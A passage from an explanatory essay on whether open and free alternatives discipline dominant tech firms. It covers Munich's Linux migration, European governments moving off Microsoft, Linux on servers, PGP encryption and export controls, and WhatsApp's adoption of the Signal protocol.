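In 2003 the city of Munich faced the same choice that owners of old PCs faced in 2025. Microsoft was ending support for Windows NT 4.0, so the city had to change systems, as Interoperable Europe's *Limux* (2008) explains. On 28 May 2003 the council voted to move to Linux and other open-source software, whose code anyone may read, change and share. eWEEK reported that the city wanted a stronger long-term position as well as savings.

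Microsoft's chief executive, Steve Ballmer, offered 90% off all Windows licences to keep the contract, according to *Munich Is Ditching Linux For Purely Political Reasons*, an article on It's FOSS, a site for Linux users. That month the *International Herald Tribune* reported that Microsoft had a special fund for governments and schools that were considering Linux, which sales staff could use to offer large discounts or, if necessary, free software. This was price discrimination, since a ministry that had never considered Linux was not eligible for these discounts.

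One concession also reached customers that had not threatened to leave. *Microsoft Fights On; Loses Munich* (Galli, 2003) reported that Microsoft had just improved the benefits for every subscriber to its main licensing scheme for organisations. However, customers had complained about the cost of that scheme since Microsoft introduced it, and their complaints may have influenced Microsoft as much as Linux did.

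The migration, known as LiMux, took ten years. Robert Jähne, who managed its software releases, writes in *Late Lessons Learned LiMux* (2024) that it really started in 2006 and finished in 2013. The city, he says, had about 1,000 IT staff spread over more than 20 organisations that ran their own affairs. About 14,800 of the city's 29,000 users eventually worked on LiMux, according to Silicon UK.

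In 2012 Munich's mayor, Christian Ude, said that LiMux, the city's Linux project, had saved more than €4 million in licence fees. Microsoft then paid Hewlett-Packard for a study, which put the cost of LiMux at about €61 million and that of staying with Windows at about €17 million. The city rejected the study's assumptions. Much of the gap depends on how many hours of training, support and reprogramming one counts as part of the switch to Linux. Munich was reorganising its computing at the same time, so there is no neutral way to divide those hours between the two.

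Ude's successor in 2014, Dieter Reiter, favoured a return to Windows. Slashdot's *Munich Council* quotes the councillor Anne Hübner as saying that users were unhappy and that about half of the city's 800 or so programs didn't run on Linux. In November 2017 the Social Democrats and the conservative CSU outvoted the Greens and two smaller parties. Putting Windows 10 on 29,000 machines would cost €49.3 million, some twelve times the saving Ude had announced, or about €1,700 per machine.

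It's FOSS attributes the reversal to politics and poor training, and defenders of LiMux often mention that Microsoft moved its German head office into Munich in 2016. Hübner's complaint is also credible. Town halls face the same applications barrier as households, because the firms that write software for registry offices and benefit payments write it for Windows. Munich could pay for workarounds, but it was too small a customer to make those firms support Linux.

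Munich's departure from Microsoft did little for other customers, but a buyer could win better terms for itself by threatening to leave. The London borough of Newham seriously considered open-source software, then signed a long-term agreement with Microsoft in 2004 on improved terms. Munich gave up this leverage when it left, because a buyer has it only while still undecided.

### European governments since 2024

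Public bodies now give different reasons for leaving proprietary software. In *Open Innovation and Open Source in Schleswig-Holstein*, Dirk Schrödter, the north German state's digital minister, lists its risks as limited control, limited transparency, security and, last, "monopolistic pricing". The Drop Times' *Schleswig-Holstein Advances Open-Source Migration Across State IT* also reports his concern about the Cloud Act, a 2018 American law that lets American authorities demand data from American companies wherever they store it. The worry became more concrete in May 2025, when the Associated Press reported that the prosecutor of the International Criminal Court had lost his Microsoft email account after the United States imposed sanctions on him. Microsoft denied that it had cut off services to the court.

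Schleswig-Holstein has gone furthest. Its cabinet decided in April 2024 to replace Microsoft's products for about 30,000 employees, and by October 2025 it had moved more than 40,000 mailboxes. By December, nearly 80% of workplaces outside the tax administration had switched to the free office suite LibreOffice, according to heise online's *Goodbye, Microsoft*. The ministry expected to save more than €15 million a year on licences, about €500 per employee, after spending €9 million on the conversion in 2026. The state spends the savings on development and support contracts, which Schrödter says help the regional economy, according to heise online's *Schleswig-Holstein drives forward the widespread use of open source*.

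heise online's *Open source migration* reports that Schrödter apologised to staff for the disruption the change caused. Kianusch Stender, an opposition politician, said that far fewer than 80% of them could work properly with the new programs. In a study described in ntv's *49 Prozent sehen Open Source in Landesverwaltung positiv* (2026), 49% of state employees rated the change positively.

The state has barely begun to replace Windows itself. Schrödter (2026) announced in August that the state chancellery was exchanging its Windows computers for Linux ones, and s3nnet's *Lesezeichen · Nachfolger von Windows* reports that just over 200 people there used Linux by late September. The state's goal is 60,000 computers, according to Niemeyer's *Was wir gerade machen, ist einzigartig* (2026).

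Elsewhere, results often fall further short of announcements. Denmark's digital ministry planned in June 2025 to move all its staff off Microsoft Office by the autumn, according to The Record's *Danish government agency to ditch Microsoft software in push for digital independence*. Instead, it ran a trial in which 38 volunteers used Collabora, an office suite built on LibreOffice. TechSpot's *Denmark gives up on replacing Microsoft Office, for now* (2026) reports that a font needed for one tester's templates was missing, random letters turned bold and some files from the finance ministry opened blank. The ministry never carried out its planned evaluation, and the trial ended in spring 2026 when the government called an election. Two ministers from the same party have since disagreed in public about which of them was responsible, according to B.T.'s *Partikollega afviser ministers forklaring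 om droppet Microsoft-alternativ* (2026).

France's digital directorate announced in April 2026 that it would move its own computers to Linux, about 350 of them according to IBTimes UK's *France Orders 2.5 Million Civil Servants To Ditch Microsoft Windows For Linux*. The government ordered the other ministries only to plan how to reduce their dependence on non-European technology, despite that headline. France's gendarmerie, a national police force, has adopted Linux successfully on a larger scale and runs it on more than 100,000 machines, according to Windows Report's *Germany’s Northmost State Ditches Microsoft Outlook, Plans to Drop Office Next*. In July 2026 the German state of Mecklenburg-Vorpommern announced a move away from Microsoft that should eventually cover more than 50,000 staff, according to Tageblatt's *Mecklenburg-Vorpommern verabschiedet sich von Microsoft* (2026).

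Some officials want to bargain with Microsoft as well as leave it. Stefan Søsted, who heads the Danish Road Safety Authority, replaced his Windows PC with an open-source one, and Computerworld's *Dansk direktør siger nu farvel til sin Microsoft-pc* (2026) presents such machines as a way for the state to negotiate harder with Microsoft and other suppliers. Fewer than ten people at his agency use them so far, but from February 2027 all 166 organisations served by the government's IT agency should be able to order them, which would make the threat to leave more believable.

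Microsoft has responded on data and legal protection. In April 2025 it promised to contest in court any order to suspend its cloud services in Europe, and in June it announced that European staff would control remote access to the systems holding European customers' data. These promises cover customers who never considered leaving, so they come closer to discipline than the discount offered to Munich. But also in June, a Microsoft lawyer told the French Senate under oath that he could not guarantee that French data would never go to American authorities. A few thousand civil servants using LibreOffice are unlikely to have prompted the promises. Microsoft had more to fear from large European customers moving their data to other cloud companies, and from governments writing rules that would require it.

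Microsoft has moved the other way on price and choice. In December 2025 it announced higher prices for most business versions of its office subscription from July 2026. At the start of 2027 it will also stop supporting Office Online Server, which lets organisations edit documents on their own servers (Behörden Spiegel, 2026). Authorities that have stayed with Microsoft will then have fewer ways to keep their documents in their own buildings.

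### Why Linux won on servers

Firms adopted Linux on their servers mainly for practical reasons rather than enthusiasm. Visitors to a website do not know or care which operating system it runs on, and their computers communicate with the server through public standards. A firm could therefore switch to Linux without asking its customers or suppliers to do the same. It also needed only a few programs, mainly a web server, a database and the software its own engineers wrote, and free web servers and databases already existed.

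Switching also costs less per machine when a firm has many identical ones. Suppose an engineer costs $200,000 a year and looks after 1,000 servers, each of which would otherwise need $500 a year in licences. By using Linux, the firm saves $300,000 a year after paying her. Her fix for a driver problem on one server works on all of them. A home user who spends a weekend on the same problem saves one licence, which probably came with the computer.

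Many early adopters were switching from expensive Unix systems, whose administrators found Linux familiar. Companies such as Red Hat sold support to firms that wanted it, and IBM said in late 2000 that it would spend $1 billion on Linux in 2001. By November 2017, all of the world's 500 fastest supercomputers ran Linux.

Microsoft at first treated Linux as an enemy. An internal memo that leaked in 1998 described open-source software as a threat to its server revenue and suggested extending common protocols to make it harder for free programs to keep up. Ballmer called Linux a cancer in 2001. In 2003 Microsoft released a Web Edition of Windows Server, restricted to running websites, for about $400, well under half the price of the standard edition. This let the company cut its price where Linux was strongest while maintaining it elsewhere, as it later did with netbooks.

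That did not win the web back, but the growth of cloud computing, in which firms rent computers by the hour, gave Microsoft another way to earn money from them. Its cloud service, Azure, began renting out Linux machines in 2012. Satya Nadella, who became chief executive in 2014, said that Microsoft loved Linux, and by 2019 Linux ran on more of the machines rented on Azure than Windows did. Firms that stay with Windows pay more for an identical machine on Azure, because the rent includes a Windows licence.

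### How free and paid software came to coexist

In *The Reaction of Financial Markets to the Releases of DeepSeek R1* (2026), Marco Taboga, an economist at the Bank of Italy, uses this history to think about AI companies. He gives four reasons why software companies stayed profitable even though some of their products had free substitutes.

1. Free and paid software often served different customers. Firms with their own engineers, very large deployments or strict rules about where data could go wanted code they could inspect and change. Most others wanted a finished system with documentation, training and a supplier to call when it failed.
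2. Sellers of paid software surrounded it with services that were harder to replace, such as managed databases, security and consulting, and stopped competing on the licence price alone.
3. Demand grew. Free web servers made it cheaper to build internet businesses, which then bought paid databases and cloud computing.
4. The incumbents adopted the free software themselves. Microsoft sold Linux on Azure, Amazon built cloud services on free databases, and Oracle acquired the company behind MySQL, a free rival to its own database.

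The last two reasons depend on complements, the things a product needs to be useful. When an operating system becomes free, customers have more to spend on the computers and services that go with it. A company that controls one of those can profit from cheaper software even if it used to sell similar software itself. This is mixed evidence that Linux disciplines Microsoft. Linux has made websites cheaper and more plentiful, even for people who have never heard of it, which is probably a larger benefit than any discount Microsoft has given. But the gain came from new firms building on free software and did not require Microsoft to improve its terms for existing Windows customers.

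Taboga also argues that open alternatives kept the sellers of paid software innovating. This is plausible, but he doesn't measure it, and the first of his reasons weakens the claim. If free and paid software served different customers, few paying customers were likely to switch, so sellers had less reason to fear the open alternatives.

He adds two qualifications. First, volunteers built much of the early free software, whereas companies spend heavily to train open-weight AI models, whose trained parameters anyone may download, and publish them for strategic reasons. Second, the industry's continued profits did not necessarily go to the firms whose main product became free. Sun Microsystems prospered in the 1990s by selling expensive servers with its own version of Unix, but it lost many of those customers to cheap machines running Linux. In 2008 it bought the company behind MySQL, hoping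 to earn money from free software too. Oracle acquired MySQL two years later by buying Sun.

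## PGP and encrypted email

A person who wants to encrypt her email needs the cooperation of everyone she writes to, whereas a firm can put Linux on its servers without asking anyone else to change.

Email providers can normally read the messages they carry. Gmail encrypts mail in transit and in storage, but Google holds the keys. With end-to-end encryption, the sender's computer encrypts the message and only the recipient's can decrypt it, so the provider cannot read it. PGP (Pretty Good Privacy) was one of the first practical programs to offer this to the public. Philip Zimmermann, an American programmer, released it for free in June 1991.

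### What both correspondents have to do

Older ciphers used the same secret key to encrypt and decrypt a message, so two people had to share the key beforehand. In 1976 Whitfield Diffie and Martin Hellman published a way round this, called public-key cryptography. Each person has a public key, which anyone can use to encrypt messages to them, and a linked private key, which decrypts those messages and which only its owner should have.

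Early versions of PGP used a method called RSA, which can be illustrated with small numbers. Suppose Carol's public key is the pair 33 and 3. To send her the number 4, you raise it to the power 3, which gives 64, divide by 33 and send the remainder, 31. Carol's private key is 7. She raises 31 to the power 7, divides by 33 and gets the remainder 4, your original number. Anyone who can split 33 into 3 × 11 can work out Carol's private key. Modern RSA keys use numbers of more than 600 digits, and nobody is known to have split a properly made one.

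The user's work consists of managing these keys.

1. **Make a key pair.** The program generates both keys and asks for a pass phrase to protect the private one.
2. **Publish the public key.** Users email it to their contacts or upload it to a key server, a public directory on the internet.
3. **Guard the private key.** Anyone who copies it and learns the pass phrase can read the owner's mail. If she loses it and has no backup, she can't read that mail herself.
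4. **Get the correspondent's public key.** It exists only if he has already made a key pair of his own.
5. **Check that the key is really his.** Traditional key servers accept a key under any name, so an impostor can upload one. Two people can compare a short code derived from the key over the telephone. Otherwise they can rely on the web of trust, in which users sign the keys they have checked. If Alice trusts Bob's judgement and Bob has signed Carol's key, Alice's program will accept Carol's key too.
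6. **Encrypt and sign.** The sender encrypts with the correspondent's public key and signs with her own private key, which shows that the message came from her and that nobody altered it.
7. **Decrypt and verify.** The correspondent decrypts with his private key and checks the signature with the sender's public key, which he must have obtained and checked in his turn.

An expert can make, publish and guard her own keys without help, but she can't encrypt a message to someone who has no keys. In December 2012 Edward Snowden, then a contractor for the US National Security Agency (NSA), wrote anonymously to the journalist Glenn Greenwald and asked him to set up PGP. Greenwald kept putting it off, even after Snowden sent instructions. Snowden then approached the film-maker Laura Poitras, who already used encryption.

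PGP users keep their ordinary email, like people who add a second messaging app instead of switching completely. Installing PGP takes only time and effort, but users gain nothing until a contact installs it too.

### Tests with beginners

Whitten and Tygar reported the best-known test of PGP in *Why Johnny Can't Encrypt* (1999). They chose version 5.0 because it had a good graphical interface by the standards of the day. Their twelve volunteers were experienced email users, but none could explain the difference between a public and a private key. Each played a member of a political campaign and had 90 minutes to send five colleagues a signed and encrypted copy of a secret itinerary.

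Four of the twelve succeeded, two of them only after prompts from a researcher posing as a colleague. Three sent the secret unencrypted by accident, and one of those apparently believed the program had encrypted it. Seven encrypted the message with their own public keys, so their colleagues couldn't read it. Only three of the eight who obtained their colleagues' keys worried about whether the keys were genuine.

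Even this test covered only the volunteer's half of the work, because the researchers had already created the five colleagues' keys, signed them and put them on a key server. *Why Johnny Still, Still Can't Encrypt* (Ruoti, Andersen and colleagues, 2015) tested ten pairs of friends in separate rooms, so both people had to learn the software. One friend had to send the other sensitive tax details using Mailvelope, a browser extension that adds PGP to Gmail and other webmail services, and the other had to reply with an encrypted code.

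Only one of the ten pairs managed to exchange encrypted email with Mailvelope. It took them the full 45 minutes, and they were the only pair in which anyone had learned about public-key cryptography before. In two pairs, the first friend never managed to send anything with the program. In two others, the recipient didn't realise that he needed to install Mailvelope to read the scrambled text. One participant sent his friend his private key and its password, although a private key only protects messages if it is kept secret. Another said, "After five minutes, I would have just given up and called." All twenty participants were students, most of them undergraduates, so the study can't show how professionals would do, though one wouldn't expect students to find software especially difficult.

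Programs can take over some of the work of using PGP. In *Secure Email* (2021), Reuter, Boudaoud and colleagues surveyed email users and tested PGP, its rival S/MIME and a newer program called pEp, which creates keys in the background. People still had trouble managing keys and setting up the software. A central service that holds everyone's keys can remove nearly all the difficulty, but users then have to trust the service, which PGP was designed to avoid.

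### How much email people encrypt

Laboratory tests can't show whether people keep using encryption once they have learned how. In *27 Years and 81 Million Opportunities Later*, Stransky, Wiese and colleagues (2022) measured everyday use in 81,612,595 emails from 37,089 users at a large German university. The study covered PGP and S/MIME, which relies on an organisation such as a certification company, rather than other users, to vouch for each person's key. Only 5.46% of the users, about 2,000 people, had ever used either. They were six times as likely to use S/MIME as PGP, probably because a university's IT staff can issue the certificates.

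Encrypted messages made up 0.06% of the total, or about 49,000, while signed messages made up 2.8%. A sender can sign without any preparation by the recipient, and many mail programs will do it automatically, but encryption requires the recipient's key.

The shortage of partners explains only part of the low figure. If people wrote to one another at random, about 0.3% of messages (5.46% of 5.46%) would pass between two people who had ever used encryption. The actual share of encrypted messages was a fifth of that. Among S/MIME users who had already exchanged certificates, and so had finished the setup, only 3.36% of emails were encrypted on average. People who read their mail in several programs encrypted less, presumably because each program needs the keys. Most messages are also not secret enough to justify an extra step, and Whitten and Tygar had warned that security is usually a secondary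 goal for users.

PGP users posed little threat to email providers. People who encrypted their Gmail messages with PGP still used Gmail, and there were too few of them to attract other users to PGP.

### Zimmermann and the export rules

PGP had more effect on the law. In the early 1990s the United States classed strong encryption as a munition, so companies needed a licence to export it. The government generally refused licences for keys longer than 40 bits. Each extra bit doubles the number of possible keys, so a 56-bit key takes 65,536 times as long to find by trial and error as a 40-bit one. Apple, Microsoft and other firms made versions of their products with weaker encryption for foreign customers. According to a 2015 history of the dispute by New America, an American think tank, many companies found it too expensive to make two versions, so Americans could end up with the weaker one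 too.

Zimmermann gave PGP to friends to distribute. Zimmermann (2001) recalled in *PGP Marks 10th Anniversary* that one of them posted it to Usenet, an early system of internet discussion groups, and marked the posting "US only" at Zimmermann's request. It soon reached other countries, and the Justice Department investigated him for about three years. During the investigation, he applied for a licence to export a printed book of PGP's source code. According to *Pretty, Pretty, Pretty Good Privacy*, by the consulting firm BRG, allowing the book would have made it hard to prosecute him for distributing the same text electronically, but a court would probably have ruled against a refusal and weakened the whole system of export controls.

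In January 1996 the prosecutors dropped the case without giving reasons. The export limits stayed in place, as the Center for Democracy and Technology, a civil liberties group, pointed out in *Victory for Zimmermann, Fundamental Privacy Issues Remain* (1996). The government then loosened them in stages. Late in 1996 it stopped treating commercial encryption as a munition, though exporters still needed licences. In 1998 it relaxed the rules for 56-bit products, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Encryption Export Controls*. In September 1999 it announced that companies could sell encryption of any key length to most foreign customers after a technical review, and the new regulations followed on 14 January 2000.

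Zimmermann (2021), in *PGP Marks 30th Anniversary*, wrote that his program "ignited" the decade of argument that led Western democracies to drop their restrictions on encryption. Companies, which were losing sales abroad, had a larger part in ending them. In 1998 the Economic Strategy Institute, a Washington research group, estimated that the controls would cost the American economy between $35 billion and $95 billion over five years. A bill to relax them had 258 sponsors in the House of Representatives, a majority. Diffie and Landau (2000), in *The Export of Cryptography in the 20th Century and the 21st*, attribute the January 2000 rules to a long "tug of war" between the computer industry and the government.

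The industry also helped defeat the Clipper chip, a related 1993 government plan to put encryption in telephones while keeping a copy of every key. *A Milestone in Encryption Control* argues that the policy of keeping copies failed mainly because companies said it would hold back American technology firms abroad.

The courts added to the pressure on the government. Daniel Bernstein, a graduate student at Berkeley, had sued for the right to publish an encryption program he had written. A federal judge ruled in his favour in December 1996, and an appeals court agreed in May 1999, four months before the government announced its most important concession. The government asked for a rehearing but changed the rules before a larger panel of judges could decide. In 1996 a judge dismissed a similar case brought by the engineer Phil Karn, who had learned in 1994 that he could export a book on cryptography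 but not a disk containing the same code.

PGP showed that one programmer could give the public strong encryption and that the government couldn't take it back. Senator Patrick Leahy used it as an argument against the Clipper chip, asking whether any sophisticated criminal would choose a telephone the government could listen to when such programs were available. By June 1999 the argument no longer depended on PGP, because researchers at George Washington University had found more than 500 foreign companies making or distributing encryption products in nearly 70 countries. With online commerce growing, US export controls on encryption would probably have fallen without Phil Zimmermann, PGP's creator, though perhaps later and with less public debate about privacy.

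Millions of people who never used PGP benefited from the change, because software companies could now include strong encryption in the browsers and other programs they sold worldwide. But the concession came from a government, and PGP had not yet forced any email provider to treat its customers differently.

### Google's End-to-End extension

In 2013 Snowden's documents revealed how much internet traffic the NSA was collecting, some of it from American technology companies. Google promised end-to-end encryption to regain users' trust, according to Naked Security's *Is E2EMail a new beginning or the end for Google’s End-to-End?* (2017). In March 2014 Google also made Gmail always use an encrypted connection to the browser, which protected every user without any effort from them.

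That June, Google released the code of End-to-End, a Chrome extension that would add PGP to webmail. In *Making end-to-end encryption easier to use*, Stephan Somogyi (2014), the Google product manager in charge, promised to put it in the Chrome Web Store once it was ready. He expected people to use it only for very sensitive messages or when they needed extra protection. According to BetaNews' *Google offers End-To-End encryption with new alpha Chrome extension*, the team asked people not to depend on it yet because a flaw could endanger journalists and human-rights workers.

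Google never released its End-to-End extension in the Chrome Web Store. In February 2017, its post *E2EMail research project has left the nest* (2017) announced that volunteers would continue the work on a version for Gmail, which "is not a Google product". The post described PGP as still too hard to use after 25 years of trying, and called the web of trust "problematic". Google hoped to replace the web of trust with Key Transparency, a public directory of keys designed to let users detect false entries.

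The experiments show that the difficulty was real, but Google also had less reason than its users to solve it. At the time, it scanned the contents of personal Gmail accounts to choose advertisements, which it stopped doing later in 2017. A provider that can't read mail also can't search it on its servers or check it properly for spam and viruses. WhatsApp did not depend on reading its users' messages, and by then it had encrypted them for everyone without asking users to manage keys.

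### What Gmail offers now, and to whom

Gmail now offers a form of end-to-end encryption, but only certain organisations can use it to send messages. Google's *Learn about Gmail Client-side encryption* lists four paid editions for large employers, schools and front-line staff. In the basic version, the sender and recipient both need S/MIME certificates, which few people have (9to5Google, 2025), and must exchange signed messages first.

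In April 2025 Google announced a version that avoids the exchange (Burke and Duplant, 2025). It requires the top business edition and an add-on called Assured Controls. Gmail users see the message in their inbox as usual. Other recipients open it in a browser, and may first have to confirm their address and create a guest account. Recipients need no keys, which removes the step where PGP users often got stuck. The feature is off until an organisation's administrator turns it on (Google, 2025). It reached phones in April 2026.

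| Gmail customer | Can send end-to-end encrypted mail? | What the recipient must do |
|---|---|---|
| Personal account | No, but can receive it | – |
| Eligible business or school edition | Yes, with S/MIME | Have a certificate and exchange signed messages first |
| Top business edition with Assured Controls | Yes, to anyone | Open it in Gmail, or in a browser as a guest |

With Gmail's feature, the sending organisation controls the keys, so the sender's employer can read the message but Google can't. This isn't the protection Zimmermann had in mind. TechEDT (2025), a technology news site, objected that because of this key control the feature is not true end-to-end encryption. Subject lines and recipients' names stay readable. Users also lose emojis, printing, email signatures and Google's AI tools in encrypted messages, and Gmail can't scan attachments for viruses. Google would have to restore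 these features or accept their loss before it could encrypt everyone's mail by default.

PGP's users probably did not prompt Gmail's end-to-end encryption. Google's *Gmail end-to-end encryption now available on mobile devices* (2026) stresses compliance and data sovereignty, the same concerns that are leading European governments to reconsider Microsoft. Large organisations with legal duties over their data can buy their email elsewhere, and Google has built a feature for them. Google describes the launch as bringing encrypted email to "all customers from small businesses to enterprises", but lists only the top edition with the add-on as eligible. By the definition of discipline used here, households have gained very little. They can read an encrypted message from a bank that pays for the feature, but can't start an encrypted conversation themselves.

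### The users PGP was meant for

Zimmermann's defenders can fairly reply that PGP never needed widespread household use. A human-rights group needs encryption among its own members and informants, who have a strong reason to learn it. Zimmermann writes that PGP helped 8,000 civilians escape danger during the Kosovo conflict, and that groups documenting war crimes in Guatemala used it to protect witnesses. His accounts are hard to check, but Poitras's case shows that PGP was useful to journalists. For them, it is irrelevant that people encrypted only 0.06% of university email.

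The weakness of this defence is that a small group of users stands out. PGP hides a message's contents but not its sender or recipient, so an eavesdropper can pick out the few people who encrypt. Several readers argued in comments on Somogyi's 2014 announcement that an encrypted message would attract no attention if nearly everyone encrypted ordinary mail. Even expert users would therefore have been safer if the provider had offered encryption to everyone, which they couldn't bring about by using PGP themselves.

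PGP has worked much better for signing software than for encrypting email. The makers of Debian, Red Hat and other Linux distributions sign their packages or the lists that identify them, and each computer checks the signature before installing an update. The public key comes with the operating system, so users don't have to make, exchange or verify keys. A few skilled people do this work for millions of others, including everyone who visits a website on a Linux server.

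This arrangement depends on one trusted body to distribute the key. PyPI, the main public library of Python software, let thousands of authors sign with their own keys. In May 2023 it stopped accepting PGP signatures because it had found that nobody could meaningfully check most of the recently used keys.

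## Signal and the encryption of WhatsApp

Beginners failed with PGP mostly because they had to find, check and guard encryption keys themselves. Moxie Marlinspike and a small group of programmers called Open Whisper Systems designed software that did this work for them. They first used their method, now known as the Signal protocol, in their own free messaging app, the forerunner of Signal. WhatsApp then adopted the protocol, and by April 2016 more than a billion people had end-to-end encryption without having to learn anything about it.

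### Keys that the phone looks after

When someone installs Signal, the app generates her keys and sends the public ones to Signal's server, which stores them under her phone number. Her friends already have that number in their address books, so their apps can fetch her keys automatically.

The arithmetic comes from Diffie and Hellman's work of 1976. Suppose every phone uses the numbers 5 and 23. Carol's phone picks a secret number, 7, raises 5 to the power 7, divides by 23 and stores the remainder, 17, on the server. When you write to her, your phone picks its own secret, 3, and gets the remainder 10 in the same way. It then raises Carol's 17 to the power 3, divides by 23 and gets the remainder 14. It sends the 10 with your message. Carol's phone raises 10 to the power 7, divides by 23 and also gets 14.

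Both phones now share a secret that never crossed the network. To find it, an eavesdropper who saw the 17 and the 10 would have to work out one of the private numbers, which is impractical with numbers as large as those real apps use. Carol's phone can be switched off when you write, because the server already has her 17. The real protocol combines several secrets computed this way, one of them using a long-term key that identifies Carol.

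PGP normally uses the same key pair for years, so a thief who gets the private key can read all the old messages he has collected. Signal uses a new key for every message. Each phone puts the shared secret through a function that is easy to calculate and impractical to reverse, which produces a key for the next message and a new secret. The phone then deletes the old ones. Someone who copies the keys on Friday can't work out Thursday's, a property called forward secrecy. When the other person replies, the phones also calculate a new shared secret from new random numbers, so the thief soon can't read later messages either.

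As with PGP, Signal and WhatsApp users can be sure that a dishonest server hasn't given them a false key only by checking it. They can do this by scanning a code on each other's phones or reading out 60 digits. PGP users were supposed to check before they wrote, but Signal and WhatsApp make the check optional, and most people probably never do it. They are trusting the company that runs the server, at least until someone checks.

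### The roll-out, 2014 to 2016

WhatsApp had 600 million users in October 2014, according to Fortune (2014). Marlinspike, who posts as moxie0, announced the partnership on 18 November in *Open Whisper Systems partners with WhatsApp to provide end-to-end encryption* (moxie0, 2014). He wrote that the two teams had been working together for half a year and that Android phones were already exchanging billions of encrypted messages a day. Encryption for group chats, pictures and other kinds of phone came later.

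The work finished on 5 April 2016. By then, moxie0 (2016) reported in *WhatsApp's Signal Protocol integration is now complete*, encryption covered messages, group chats, attachments, voice notes and calls on seven phone systems, including those on old Nokias. Once the app recognised that a contact's phone could handle encryption, it would no longer send that contact anything unencrypted. Encryption was automatic, so users could not forget to turn it on, as some test subjects using PGP had forgotten to encrypt.

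Facebook, which had bought WhatsApp in 2014, was more cautious about encrypting its own Messenger. Messenger adopted the protocol in 2016 for "Secret Conversations", which Signal noted was not the default. It began encrypting personal chats by default only in December 2023.

### Why WhatsApp did it

In *end-to-end encryption*, published the day the work finished, WhatsApp's founders, Jan Koum and Brian Acton, cited data theft and government attempts to weaken encryption. Koum added that his family left the Soviet Union partly because people there could not speak freely. His dislike of surveillance seems to have been genuine. *Hey There!* (Knight, 2026), a *New Yorker* history of WhatsApp, describes the walkie-talkies Koum kept on his desk to remind him how simple the app should be, next to a note from Acton that began "No ads!"

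Koum had already told the story of his childhood in March 2014, a month after Facebook agreed to pay $19 billion for WhatsApp. In a post on WhatsApp's blog, he answered people who feared what Facebook would do with their data, writing that respect for privacy was "coded into our DNA". Work on the encryption began about two months later, so the encryption also served to reassure worried customers.

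Edward Snowden's revelations in 2013 had made more people worry about surveillance, and The Next Web (2014) linked WhatsApp's adoption of encryption to the interest in encryption that followed. Rivals already appealed to people with these concerns. Apple had encrypted messages between iPhones end to end since 2011. Telegram, which launched in 2013 and advertised its privacy, reported nearly five million sign-ups in a single day in February 2014, when WhatsApp had a long outage.

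Encryption also cost WhatsApp little. The company had a staff of about fifty, too few to easily design a new protocol for seven phone systems, but Open Whisper Systems offered a finished one with free code. WhatsApp charged users a dollar a year and sold no advertising, so it lost no revenue when it could no longer read their messages. Google, which scanned Gmail for its advertisers, would have lost some revenue.

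Of these explanations, the founders' convictions and the low cost seem the strongest. Competition may have influenced the timing, but the change did not require large numbers of customers to leave. WhatsApp grew by some 100 million users between the spring and autumn of 2014, and passed a billion before the roll-out was complete. Signal's following was tiny by comparison, with fewer than a million people a month downloading it as late as January 2020. Its programmers changed WhatsApp by building encryption that worked and then helping a much larger company install it. WhatsApp might have encrypted its messages without them, as Apple had, but probably later and less well.

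### What WhatsApp kept

The Signal protocol protects the content of messages but does not hide metadata, the other information a messaging company can learn, such as who a user's contacts are, when she is online and which phone she uses. In August 2016, four months after the encryption was complete, WhatsApp announced that it would share users' phone numbers, device information and usage data with Facebook. The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), an American digital rights group, complained that the update screen mentioned only harmless new features and hid the data sharing behind a "Read more" link. EFF was the kind of expert critic Hirschman had in mind, but WhatsApp went ahead with the data sharing.

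Signal keeps little data about its users. When the American government demanded information on two accounts in 2016, Open Whisper Systems could supply only when each was created and when it last connected, according to Increment, a technology magazine. WhatsApp says that it keeps no logs of who everyone is messaging or calling, but its users cannot verify this.

WhatsApp had adopted Signal's encryption, but Facebook still owned the app and could change everything else about it. WhatsApp co-founder Brian Acton left in 2017. In the summer of 2025 WhatsApp introduced advertising after promising for ten years not to, but kept the ads out of people's chats. Conversations with the company's AI assistant inside WhatsApp are not end-to-end encrypted. These changes did not break the encryption of private messages, but users had no say in them because the founders' promises had never been binding.

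### January 2021

The next change to WhatsApp's terms did make people leave. In early January 2021, WhatsApp notified its two billion users that they had to accept a new privacy policy (TechCentral, 2021). According to Fortune (2021), those who had not agreed by 8 February would lose their accounts, except in the European Union and Britain, where privacy law was stricter and people saw a different policy.

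The notice revived the complaints of 2016. WhatsApp insisted that the new terms did not expand its ability to share data with Facebook and mostly concerned messages to businesses, which some firms would now handle with Facebook's help. The 2016 change had gone mostly unnoticed, according to *What does the WhatsApp privacy update mean for you?* (2021) from Be Connected, an Australian government site, but this time everyone had to read a pop-up and press a button.

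DW reported that Signal had 17.8 million downloads between 5 and 12 January, up from 285,000 the week before. Telegram announced 25 million new users in 72 hours (Sobowale, 2021). WhatsApp's terms were one cause, and another was Elon Musk telling his followers to "Use Signal" on 7 January, the day after the attack on the US Capitol. The rush was also short, according to estimates of first-time downloads in *WhatsApp Rivals See Nearly 1,200% Growth Ahead of Privacy Policy Deadline* (Chan, 2021).

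| First-time downloads | January 2020 | January 2021 | April 2020 | April 2021 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Signal | 1.0 million | 50.6 million | 1.3 million | 2.8 million |
| Telegram | 16.6 million | 63.5 million | 27 million | 26.2 million |

The two apps had about 97 million more downloads that January than a year earlier. Even if each extra download came from a different WhatsApp user, that is under 5% of WhatsApp's users. In the earlier example, switching to a messenger 50% better than the old one was worthwhile only after 40% of a person's contacts had moved.

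WhatsApp had removed the main reason to switch by adopting Signal's encryption, so Signal was probably less than 50% better for most people. If it was 10% better, the threshold rises to 48%. Telegram was worse on encryption, since its ordinary chats are not end-to-end encrypted.

Some circles of friends may have passed the threshold together, but few people deleted WhatsApp. Carla Griggio and two colleagues at Aarhus University studied how users reacted. About 26% of participants wanted to switch, and a quarter of those succeeded, according to the university's *Are we really free to choose how we communicate online?* Only 0.5% uninstalled WhatsApp, so most of those who succeeded must have kept it alongside the new app. The researchers blamed network effects, missing features and the nuisance of having contacts scattered across several apps.

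Clemens and Özcan reach a similar result in *Obfuscation and Shrouding with Network Effects*, using a formal model in which some users mind data collection and others don't notice it. The dominant messenger starts collecting data only once everyone has joined. The users who don't notice never leave, so anyone who minds must give up those contacts to switch. This matches WhatsApp's timing fairly well, since it began sharing data with Facebook after reaching a billion users.

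### What the departures achieved

On 15 January 2021 WhatsApp postponed the deadline to 15 May. In *Giving More Time For Our Recent Update* (2021), the company blamed misinformation and promised that nobody would lose an account on 8 February. BuzzFeed News reported that WhatsApp bought full-page newspaper advertisements in India, its largest market, to say that it could not read private messages.

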